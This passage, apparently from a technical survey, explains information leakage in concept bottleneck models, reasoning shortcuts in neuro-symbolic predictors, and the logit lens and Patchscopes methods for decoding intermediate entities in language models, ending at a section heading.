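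A likely explanation is that Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same recorded attributes, so a network can predict leg colour by recognising the species from its head. This would give the right leg colour for nearly every bird in the dataset, but it would fail for a bird with unusual legs. It also reverses the intended reasoning, because the model would identify the species first and derive the attributes from it.

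Saliency maps are uncertain evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that existing saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues tested the dependence on irrelevant pixels more directly. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The joint model got 6.9 per cent of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1 per cent on the original photographs. The pasted pictures may be harder in other ways, but the increase suggests that the concept scores depended partly on the background.

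The end-to-end network depended more on the background than the joint model did, misidentifying 62.7 per cent of the birds on shuffled backgrounds, compared with 48.2 per cent. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the joint model's concept stage was trained on each attribute against many backgrounds.

### Two measures of leakage

If a model predicts the answer better than anyone could from the true concepts, its scores must contain something else. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this surplus as a measure:

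Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

Kalampalikis and colleagues applied it to pictures of ten kinds of clothing, with eight concepts. The concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, and no other concept separates them. The best accuracy possible from the true concepts is 60 per cent. A standard joint bottleneck reached 91.19 per cent, a surplus of about 31 points, even though 96.74 per cent of its concept predictions were correct. As they replaced more of its concept scores with true values, its accuracy fell towards 60 per cent, like that of the model in the red wings example.

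Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage in units of information:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the true answer, c the true concepts and ĉ the predicted scores. H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the answer given the true concepts, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty given the scores as well. For the two red-winged species, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty because A and B are equally likely. The score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

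Researchers can estimate this on real data by training two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the scores. Each classifier's average −log(probability given to the right answer) estimates the corresponding H. Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information the scores contained. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true leakage. With little data, some estimates were negative, which true leakage cannot be, so small values are hard to interpret.

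Neither measure can detect leakage when the concept list is complete. In the bird data, the 112 true attributes identify every species, so no model can exceed the accuracy they allow, and H(y | c) is 0. The "leg colour" score may still carry information about the beak. The measure in the first section can reveal this because it compares each score with its own true concept. A surplus of zero is also weak evidence against leakage when a model predicts the concepts poorly, because its concept errors can offset the benefit it gets from leakage.

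### Why rounding to 0 or 1 is not a complete cure

Rounding concept scores removes the difference between 0.6 and 0.7. Lockhart and colleagues argue that this prevents leakage completely, and their results are consistent with that. When they repeated the test with missing digits, the model scored 67.3 per cent with ordinary concept scores and 50.5 per cent with rounded ones.

These tests had only one or two concepts, however, and g made few mistakes. Mistakes can also leak information about the class. Suppose species A and B are equally common and both have a red wing, but g misses it in 20 per cent of A and never in B. If f predicts A from a 0 and B from a 1, it is right for 20 per cent of A and all of B, or 60 per cent overall, whereas the true concept would allow only 50 per cent.

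A long list of 0/1 values can also reveal far more than the names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues invented meaningless concepts by drawing random dividing lines through the space of digit images and recording the side on which each image fell. They then predicted odd or even from these concepts:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from 0/1 values (%) | Accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
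| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

Whether the middle column shows leakage depends on the definition. Even-numbered digits may happen to be more common on one side of a random line, in which case the concept's true value is informative, and neither measure would count that as leakage. Under either definition, though, high accuracy from a set of concepts doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful.

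### Roman law as a description of photographs

This warning matters most for newer bottlenecks that don't use human annotation. A vision-language model converts the picture and a phrase for each concept into vectors, and the concept's score is how closely the two vectors match. A language model can supply hundreds of these phrases.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept phrases with random strings of letters in one test and with terms from Roman law in another. A common type of bottleneck still classified over 85 per cent of photographs correctly on a task with 100 kinds of object.

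The reason is that both of its stages are linear. The first multiplies the picture's vector v by a matrix W_c to get the concept scores, and the second multiplies the scores by a matrix W_f to get the answer. Together they multiply v by a single matrix, W = W_f W_c. With enough concepts, training can produce a W_f that gives almost any W the task requires, whatever the concepts are called. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises cats partly by "doors" and "body paint".

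Tapli and colleagues inserted a non-linear step before the concept scores so that the two matrices no longer merge. With random strings as concepts, the model's accuracy then fell by about 25 percentage points, from 85.47 per cent with relevant concepts to about 60 per cent. Guessing would get 1 per cent, so their description of this as forcing the prediction through the concepts seems too strong. They do say that such models need further tests for leakage.

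### What the repairs cost

Most repairs reduce accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each repaired model and for a less restricted model on the same task.

| Repair | Task | With the repair | Less restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the stages independently | Birds | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Pass on only 0/1 values | Birds | 70.6 | 73.8 |
| Limit which concepts each class can use | Birds | 71.1 | 73.8 |
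| Limit which concepts each class can use | Clothing | 57.1 | 91.2 |
| Average repeated 0/1 votes | Odd or even digits | 59.8 | 64.2 |
| Non-linear step, with a teacher | 100 kinds of object | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Independent training works because f is never given scores such as 0.6 or 0.7 during training, so it can't learn to treat them differently. Kalampalikis and colleagues instead limit which concepts each class can depend on. In their clothing model, "T-shirt" can depend on "tops" but not on "shoes". The fall in accuracy from 91.2 to 57.1 per cent is what a successful repair should produce, because the eight concepts justify at most 60 per cent.

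Lockhart and colleagues use repeated voting to keep a measure of uncertainty. They run the concept stage many times with random parts switched off, round the score each time, and average the results. If a photograph is too blurred to show the wing, the votes should split, which is legitimate information. On artificial data where real doubt about the concept indicated the class, voting reached 95.2 per cent, compared with 51.9 for a single rounded score.

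The teacher in the last row is an unrestricted classifier whose outputs the bottleneck learns to imitate. Without the teacher, the bottleneck scored 82.3 per cent. Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own short list of concepts, so "doors" need not influence a choice between two breeds of cat. They report no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary bottleneck that has the same number of concepts. Almudévar and colleagues train an additional output to predict each score from the true concept alone. This should bring the scores of 0.6 and 0.7 closer together, since both birds have red wings.

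### The argument for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the field should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Concept lists outside benchmarks are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. A model without leakage cannot use helpful information that is missing from the list, and people are unlikely to adopt a much less accurate model.

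He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose one can split the bottleneck into the concept scores, which a correction changes, and a remainder R, which it leaves alone. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

where X is the picture, Y the answer and C the true concepts. It requires R to hold everything the picture reveals about the answer that the listed concepts don't. The second, localisation, requires that whatever a concept contributes to the answer sits in its own score, where a correction can reach it. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalises wrong answers after all the concepts have their true values.

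He tested this on birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes, comparing an independent bottleneck with a hybrid whose answer stage received the 22 scores and 500 unnamed values. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, but the hybrid identified 73.31 per cent of the birds and the independent bottleneck 47.61 per cent. Correcting concepts also improved the hybrid's answers, but not those of a hybrid trained without the extra term.

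This result is consistent with the collapse of the clothing model. Correcting the clothing model's concept scores erased the extra information they contained, whereas the hybrid holds that information in its unnamed values, which corrections leave unchanged.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the hybrid is no less interpretable. For each species, he listed the five inputs that each model's answer stage weighted most heavily. On average, the two lists shared 4.31 entries, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.01.

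The overlap shows that the hybrid uses the named concepts in a similar way, but not that they explain its answers, because many small weights on 500 unnamed values can add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid's lead of almost 26 points must come largely from those values. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete. An incomplete list can't fully explain a bird's species, but it can fully explain a model's prediction, since an independent bottleneck computes its answer entirely from its 22 scores, even when that answer is wrong. The hybrid is the better choice for someone who wants accurate answers and the ability to correct them, but its concepts show only part of how it reached an answer.

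### When correcting a few concepts makes things worse

The extra training term covers only cases where a person corrects every concept, but a person who checks a prediction will usually correct only the few concepts that look wrong. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied such partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026).

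Localisation and sufficiency provably don't make it safe to correct a model's concepts. For any given increase in error, one can construct a model that satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes, but in which correcting the concepts increases the error by more than that amount.

Correcting a wrong attribute prediction can make a model's final answer wrong. Suppose an unnamed value records whether a bird's tail matches its predicted wing colour. The bird has a black tail and red wings, but the model predicts black wings and stores "same". The answer stage combines "black wing" with "same", infers a black tail and predicts the right species. If a person then corrects the wing colour to red, the unnamed value still holds "same", so the answer stage infers a red tail and predicts the wrong species.

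Verghese and colleagues tested how often corrections do harm by training hybrids on 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the bird data. They corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and measured the loss (the average error on the answers) after each correction. Correcting all 50 concepts increased the loss by 0.0198 on average without any special training, and reduced it by 0.0019 with Espinosa Zarlenga's term. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the loss at some point rose above its value before any correction.

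They added a second training term, which penalises the model whenever one more correction makes the answer worse:

max(loss after the next correction − loss before it, 0).

This reduced the share of harmful orders from 91.2 to 51.4 per cent. It hardly affected accuracy, which was 77.94 per cent with neither term, 78.21 with Espinosa Zarlenga's and 78.11 with both. The concept predictions became slightly less accurate, with an average squared error of 0.1461, compared with 0.1410 with neither term.

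The 91.2 per cent figure overstates the problem in this test, because an order counts as harmful if the loss rises at all. The largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054, and the new term reduced it to 0.0004. But these are averages over many photographs, and a person corrects one at a time. A small average can hide cases like the red wing, in which a true correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. The harm was also greater when the chosen concepts left more about the species unexplained, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage most necessary.

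## Digit sums and driving decisions: right answers from mislabelled concepts

The bottleneck models for knees and birds learned their concepts from human annotations, which many models lack. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network predicts concepts from the input and a fixed logical rule derives the answer from them. The designers write a rule about "pedestrian" and "red light", usually train the network only on the right answers, and expect its outputs to acquire those meanings. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that such models often learn reasoning shortcuts instead, as did the model in the first section that called every square a circle.

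To define a shortcut precisely, let g be the true concepts in an input and β the rule, so the right answer is β(g). Suppose the network outputs α(g) whenever the true concepts are g. The function α is a remapping of the concepts, and it fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training.

The identity, α(g) = g, always fits, and any other remapping that fits is a reasoning shortcut. Unlike leakage, a shortcut doesn't require extra information in the scores, because the outputs can be exact 0s and 1s and still be mislabelled.

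### Two binary digits

The smallest example has two pictures, each of a handwritten 0 or 1. The same network processes each picture separately, so only four remappings are possible. Which of them fit depends on the rule and on the pairs that occur in training:

| Remapping | Exclusive-or, all pairs | Sum, all pairs | Sum, unequal pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | fits | fits | fits |
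| 0 and 1 swapped | fits | fails | fits |
| Everything labelled 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| Everything labelled 1 | fails | fails | fails |

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two digits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A model that mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 still gets every XOR right, because the swap doesn't change whether two digits differ. If the task is to add the digits instead, a pair of 0s reveals the swap, because the model answers 2 instead of 0. But if the training data contains only unequal pairs, the sum is always 1, and the model again gets every training answer right.

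For XOR, training on more pictures doesn't prevent the swap, and measuring the accuracy of the answers on new pictures doesn't reveal it. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained 20 networks on this task in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*. All 20 learned to give the right answers, but 11 had learned the swap, about as many as you'd expect from 20 coin tosses.

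A later survey by Marconato and colleagues describes a quick test for models that process each digit separately. A rule passes if it gives a different answer for each pair of equal digits. The sum passes because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are different, and XOR fails because it gives 0 for both pairs. The last column of the table suggests that passing doesn't protect against mislabelled concepts if equal pairs never occur in training.

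The survey also points out that shortcuts are harmless to someone who only wants the answers. They matter when a person reads the concepts as an explanation, or uses them for something else.

### How many shortcuts a task allows

A network that processes both pictures together has many more shortcuts, because it can map any pair to any other pair with the same answer. For XOR, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0, and the network can map each of them to either one, which makes 2² = 4 possibilities. The two unequal pairs also have four, so 4 × 4 = 16 remappings give the right answers, and all but the correct one are shortcuts, which leaves 15.

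Each group of M combinations of concepts that share an answer multiplies the number of remappings that fit by Mᴹ. This gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings for XOR with three digits and about 5 × 10⁷⁸ for adding two digits from 0 to 9. One of the remappings for addition swaps the left and right digits.

If the same network processes each digit separately, only the correct labelling always gives the right sums, because two copies of a digit c must add up to 2c, so c must be labelled c. The correct labelling is also the only one that works for the XOR of three digits. Swapping 0 and 1 would turn three 0s into three 1s, whose XOR is 1 instead of 0.

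Marconato and colleagues tested both designs on these two tasks, with every combination of digits in the training data. They used three systems that combine a network with a rule:

- DeepProbLog calculates the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. For a sum of 3, these are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0).
- The semantic loss is a training penalty for concepts that contradict the answer under the rule. A separate small network produces the answer.
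- Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

The experiments included only training runs that had learned to answer almost perfectly. When the network saw all the digits together, every such run on XOR had learned a shortcut, as had 83 to 100 per cent of those on addition, depending on the system. No run had learned one when the network processed each digit separately. The three systems behave alike because all accept any definite concept values that lead to the right answer.

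For DeepProbLog and similar systems, if counting shows that the identity is the only remapping that fits, a model that predicts the answers as well as possible must also have the right concepts. But this result, which the survey sets out, assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

### Sums in which every digit is wrong

Separate processing stops being enough when the training data leaves out some pairs. Marconato and colleagues showed this with a task called MNIST-EvenOdd, in which the training data contains only these sums:

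- 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8
- 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9

Each of these pairs happens to have one digit below 5 and one that is 5 or more. A network can therefore add 5 to every small digit and subtract 5 from every large one without changing any training sum. It reads 0 + 6 as 5 + 1 and 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, and gets every training sum right while misreading all ten digits. On a new pair such as 2 + 3, it would read 7 + 8 and answer 15.

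Other shortcuts also fit the equations. The network's label for 6 determines its labels for the other even digits, and six choices of that label keep them all between 0 and 9. The odd digits also allow six choices, so 36 remappings fit. (The paper's appendix gives seven for each group, but its equations allow only six.) Each wrong choice mislabels all five digits in its group.

The table shows test F1 scores out of 100, first for the sums and then for the digits. The entropy penalty in the last two rows discourages the network from using some labels much more often than others.

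| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Also redraw the input | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Also labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three additions | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

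With logic tensor networks, the score for the sums is 98.1 or 98.2 in four of the five rows, while the score for the digits is either below 1 or above 98, so it is impossible to tell these models apart by their answers.

In the runs that Marconato and colleagues show, DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks used only three different labels for all ten digits. The equations allow this. For instance, a network can read 0 + 6 as 2 + 4, 2 + 8 as 4 + 6, 4 + 6 as 6 + 4, and 4 + 8 as 6 + 6.

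### Using the digits for a different calculation

A smaller experiment shows how such labels can fail in a new task. The training data had three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. One shortcut labels 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, which still gives the correct sums of 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying the labels instead would turn 0 × 2 into 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 3 into 0 × 4 = 0, so two of the three products would be wrong.

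All three systems learned the wrong digits from the sums and scored an F1 of 0.0 on the digits. The semantic loss still scored 99.5 on the sums, while the other two scored below 70.

Learning from products alone leaves different ambiguities. The products 0 × 1 = 0, 0 × 2 = 0 and 1 × 3 = 3 force the network to read 0 correctly, but it can swap 1 and 3 and read 2 as any digit. Digit scores ranged from 37.6 to 78.1, while product scores were at least 98.1. The semantic loss and logic tensor networks never recognised the 2.

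When Marconato and colleagues trained each system on sums and products together, its score for the digits rose to between 98.3 and 99.8. Any remapping of the digits then had to fit both rules. The products require the system to read 0 as 0, and the sums then determine the other three digits. This remedy needs no concept labels, but it needs a second task that depends on the same concepts and rules out the shortcuts the first allows.

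### Pedestrians and red lights

Suppose a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that outputs "red light" for every pedestrian will still stop the car at the right times. The network must correctly label a road with neither, but it can label each of the other three situations (pedestrian, red light, or both) as any of the three and still make the right decision. That gives 3³ = 27 possible mappings, including the identity, which labels every situation correctly.

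If each output could depend only on its own concept, the identity would again be the only mapping left. This is easy to arrange for digits because each one is in a separate picture. But a pedestrian and a traffic light appear in the same frame, so the network that detects one also receives the other as input.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with an autonomous ambulance that uses the same concepts but has a rule allowing it to pass a red light in an emergency. If its network reads a pedestrian as a red light during an emergency, the ambulance drives on. The survey adds that the first car would report a red light as its reason for stopping when there was none. It also notes that a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would cover only whatever triggers the output named "pedestrian".

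These are thought experiments, and nobody in this work measured how a driving model behaves after such a change of rule. But Marconato and colleagues measured concepts on BDD-OIA, a set of frames from real driving videos, each annotated for 21 concepts and four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right). They used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the actions comply with the rules. The scores are again F1 out of 100.

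| What DeepProbLog learned from | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with the entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Both, with the entropy penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Anyone choosing a model by its driving decisions would pick the second one, even though its concepts are much worse than those of the models trained with concept labels. Without those labels, the network mapped all the situations that led to some actions to a single combination of concepts.

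The 39.4 reflects more than shortcuts, though. Even with full concept labels the score stays near 60, so training without them accounts for at most about 21 points of the shortfall. Some of the rest comes from the annotations, which mark the concepts that would justify a left turn as absent in many frames where the right action includes turning left. The scores are also averages over all 21 concepts, so they don't show how often the network confused a pedestrian with a red light.

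### Why two labels were not enough

Labelling some concepts is the most direct remedy. In MNIST-EvenOdd, labels for the digits 4 and 9 should be enough. Any wrong solution for the even digits mislabels all of them, so if 4 is right, the other even digits must be too. The same holds for 9 and the odd digits. Yet with these labels alone, the digit scores were 0.1, 21.5 and 0.2.

The count of remappings applies only to models that have trained perfectly, and these had not. DeepProbLog got stuck at a solution that was wrong about many sums and about the labelled digits. With logic tensor networks, the labels interfered with learning the sums, so Marconato and colleagues gave the labels a weight of only 0.01. The model trained with the semantic loss learned to recognise 4 and 9 but not the other digits, probably because its separate answer network doesn't have to follow the rule, so recognising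 4 correctly does little to correct its label for 6.

Adding the entropy penalty solved most of this for DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks. The two remedies seem to complement each other. The penalty discourages using only three labels for ten digits, but it can't rule out the shortcut that adds or subtracts 5, because that shortcut uses all ten labels. The labels for 4 and 9 rule it out.

### Redrawing the input

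Another remedy is to require that a second network, a decoder, can reconstruct the picture from the predicted concepts. If the first network labels both 4 and 8 as "6", that label doesn't determine which digit to draw. Requiring the decoder to redraw each digit from that digit's label alone therefore rules out any remapping that gives two digits the same label. In MNIST-EvenOdd, that leaves two of the 36 remappings, the identity and the shortcut that adds or subtracts 5.

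The second one survives because the decoder learns along with the labels. It can learn to draw a 0 whenever it receives the label "5", and its pictures will look perfect. The rendering engine that draws PrAE's predictions, by contrast, always draws a shape labelled "size 5" at size 5.

In practice, reconstruction alone removed none of the shortcuts in the digit experiment. The decoder redrew both digits together, which is less demanding. It also received unnamed values meant to describe the handwriting, and nothing prevented those values from encoding which digit it was, although the theory assumes that the two kinds of information stay separate. Marconato and Teso (2023) had already discussed the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*.

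### One labelled picture of each concept

More recent methods use concept labels more economically. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start with a single labelled example of each concept. Their network converts every picture into a vector. The average vector of the labelled pictures of a concept c is its prototype, p_c, and the probability that a new picture with vector z shows c is

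P(c) = exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − p_k‖²),

where the sum runs over all the concepts k that c competes with, such as the ten digits.

Here a labelled picture affects training on every picture, whereas in an ordinary network it affects training only when the network processes that picture. If a sum comes out wrong, training moves the vectors of the two digits, and the prototypes closest to those vectors have the most influence on where they move. A 3 that already resembles the labelled 3 will tend to stay near it.

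With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's F1 score for the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 4 to 96 per cent. Its F1 score on Kand-Logic, a set of scenes with coloured shapes that follow a logical pattern, rose from 25 to 94 per cent. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on the driving scenes.

The analysis of how many shortcuts remain assumes that all pictures of a concept are closest to the same prototype. Handwritten digits nearly meet this assumption. Pedestrians can look very different from one another, so a single example may represent that concept less well.

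*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a list of possible solutions. If two digits add up to 10, there are nine possible pairs, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The method, Soft-PNet, weights candidate pairs by how well they match the prototypes, then trains the network towards the weighted average.

Suppose the pictures show a 3 and a 7, so their sum is 10. The prototypes give the first picture a probability of 0.6 for 3 and 0.3 for 8, and the second 0.7 for 7 and 0.1 for 2. The pair (3, 7) then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and (8, 2), which also sums to 10, has 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If the other pairs that sum to 10 are negligible, (3, 7) receives 0.42/0.45, or 93 per cent of the total. The sum has raised the probability that the first picture is a 3 from 0.6 to 0.93, and the prototypes have kept the network from favouring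 (8, 2).

Soft-PNet recognised 96 per cent of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 27 per cent for an earlier method that also searches through possible solutions but has no labelled examples. On 4 × 4 Sudoku boards labelled only as valid or invalid in training, the figures were 99 and 32 per cent.

The Sudoku result shows why a few labels can be necessary. Swapping all the 1s and 3s on a valid board produces another valid board, and so does any other renaming of the four digits. There are 24 such renamings (including the one that changes nothing), and no number of boards marked valid or invalid can tell them apart. A renaming picked at random would get a quarter of the digits right on average, not far from the earlier method's 32 per cent.

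So these comparisons mostly measure the value of having labelled examples at all. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method also has labelled examples, which makes it a closer comparison. Soft-PNet recognised concepts at least as well as that method, and each pass through the training data took up to 50 per cent less time. It also doesn't need a training objective designed for each task.

### Models that report their doubt

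When labels are unavailable and several remappings fit, a model's predictions can at least reflect uncertainty about the affected concepts. BEARS, which Marconato and other colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with an ensemble. According to van Krieken and colleagues, it trains several predictors to learn different remappings and then combines their outputs.

In the XOR task, one predictor might label the digits correctly and another might swap them. Given pictures of a 1 and a 0, the first outputs (1, 0) and the second outputs (0, 1). An ensemble that averages them gives each pair a probability of 0.5. Both pairs have an XOR of 1, so the ensemble gives that answer a probability of 1. In the driving example, both predictors would output "stop", but one would give a pedestrian as the reason and the other a red light.

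This works only if the predictors learn different remappings. If each learned the swap with a probability of 11/20, as in the 20 runs above, two predictors trained independently would agree about half the time. Five would all agree about 7 per cent of the time, and the ensemble would then assign high confidence to labels that might all be wrong.

A single predictor usually can't express this kind of doubt, because most neuro-symbolic systems assume that the concepts are independent given the input. The network outputs one probability for each concept, and the system multiplies them to get the probability of a combination. Suppose it gives the first digit a probability p of being 1 and the second a probability q. Then

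P(XOR = 1) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

This equals 1 only if one of the probabilities is 1 and the other is 0. If the model favours neither value for either digit, then p = q = 0.5, each of the four pairs has a probability of 0.25, and the answer has a probability of 0.5. The model can therefore predict the answer with certainty only if it also predicts both digits with certainty, even if those digits are wrong.

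van Krieken and colleagues prove that, with this assumption, a model can represent its uncertainty about shortcuts only in extremely rare cases. Other researchers had doubted that the assumption does much harm in practice. van Krieken and colleagues reply that those researchers had tested it on a problem without shortcuts.

Dropping the independence assumption is necessary but not sufficient, because more flexible models also tend to become certain during training. van Krieken and colleagues gave a network four outputs, one for each pair of digits, and trained it to spread probability evenly over all pairs that match the answer. It learned to solve XOR while giving each of the two matching pairs a probability of 0.5. A model with independent concepts learned nothing from the same training objective.

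One drawback is the number of output combinations, which grows from four for two binary digits to more than two million for the 21 driving concepts. The training objective can also create unnecessary uncertainty. For a sum of 1, it favours equal probabilities on (0, 1) and (1, 0), even though a network that processes each digit separately could learn to tell 0 from 1 using the other sums.

### Checking the rules before training

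The number of possible shortcuts depends on the rule and on the combinations in the training data, so one can look for them before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the search as a puzzle with constraints. In their first example, a network has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, meant to stand for the digits 0 to 3. The training data establishes only that n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. If each output must stand for a different digit, eight assignments satisfy both constraints, and the network may learn any of them.

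A simple check for shortcuts is to swap two labels in a valid assignment and see if the result is still valid. If it is, there is a shortcut, but finding no valid swap doesn't prove that there are none. In MNIST-EvenOdd, only two remappings give all ten digits different labels, and turning one into the other takes five swaps at once (0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on), so no single swap would reveal the second. Takemura and colleagues construct a case in which the check fails even though the constraints link all the outputs together.

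They therefore use a solver, a program that searches for every assignment satisfying a set of constraints. If it finds only the intended assignment, the task has no shortcuts. Otherwise, a second procedure adds constraints until no alternatives remain, which takes at most as many rounds as there are alternatives. No known algorithm can do the first check quickly for every set of constraints, and finding the smallest set of additions is also hard.

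The result depends on which assignments the solver searches. Another of the paper's examples has the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If every digit must have a different label, only the intended assignment works and the task appears to be safe. But a network can read both 2 and 4 as "3", and 3 as "2", and still get the correct sums, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The solver can search with or without the restriction, and searching without it is safer if the network could give two digits the same label.

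The list of alternatives also shows which labels would be most useful to collect. In the example with four outputs, learning that n₁ stands for 1 means that n₂ must stand for 2, which reduces the eight assignments to two. (Takemura and colleagues give four, which is correct if two outputs may stand for the same digit.) A label for n₀ then leaves only one assignment. In favourable cases like this one, the number of labels required grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. In the worst case, someone has to label every output whose meaning differs between the alternatives.

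## Two-step questions in language models: decoding the unstated middle entity

A language model could complete "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" with "Paris" in two steps, from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. France is the middle entity, and it appears in neither the question nor the answer. Unlike a neuro-symbolic predictor, which has an output named "pedestrian" even if that label is wrong, the language model has no output for the country. To find out whether the model used France, researchers have to decode it from the hidden states and then test whether the answer depends on it.

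A model could answer "Paris" to this question without using France as an intermediate step, because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and many texts mention the two together.

### How the answer builds up

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, splits text into tokens and keeps a hidden state for each token's position. Every layer adds two vectors to that state:

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾.

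Here r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the hidden state after layer i. The vector a⁽ⁱ⁾ comes from attention, which brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ comes from an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position ("is") by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

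If the model takes both steps, the early layers might add France to the hidden state at "stands", where the description of the country ends. Attention would then copy France to "is", and later layers would add Paris. Each layer runs only once per token. If France reaches "is" after the layers that hold facts about capitals, the second step can fail even though the model has both facts.

### Two ways to decode a hidden state

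The logit lens applies the output matrix to a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there:

p = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where h is the hidden state, norm the rescaling that the model applies before its output, W the output matrix, and softmax the function that turns scores into probabilities. It works because every layer adds to the same vector, so a middle state often resembles a rough draft of the final one. If "France" gets a high probability at "stands", the lens has found the middle entity.

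A low probability is harder to interpret. The output matrix is for predicting the next token, and the token after "stands" is "is", so France could be present in a form that the matrix doesn't pick up. The lens also gives only single tokens and often produces nonsense in early layers. (The tuned lens reduces the second problem by training a correction for each layer.)

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, let the model describe the hidden state in words instead. For the Eiffel Tower question, the procedure is:

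1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at "stands" after some layer.
2. Give the model a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder, "x".
3. At a chosen layer, replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue writing, and check whether it describes France.

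The logit lens is the special case of inserting the state at the last layer, where only the output step remains. Inserting it earlier gives the model more layers to interpret the state, but those layers can also add information. If the saved state contains only "Eiffel Tower", the model might write "a tower in Paris, France", and a careless check would count that as finding France in the state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the remaining computation can decode the information from the state, not that the state stores all of it. At least the model has no access to the rest of the original question when it processes the second prompt.

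They also used the method to trace how the model Vicuna 13B processes a name across its layers. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the state at the last word produced "Country in the United Kingdom" after the first two layers, the title "Princess of Wales" after layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself after layer 6.

### Whether models recall the middle entity and use it

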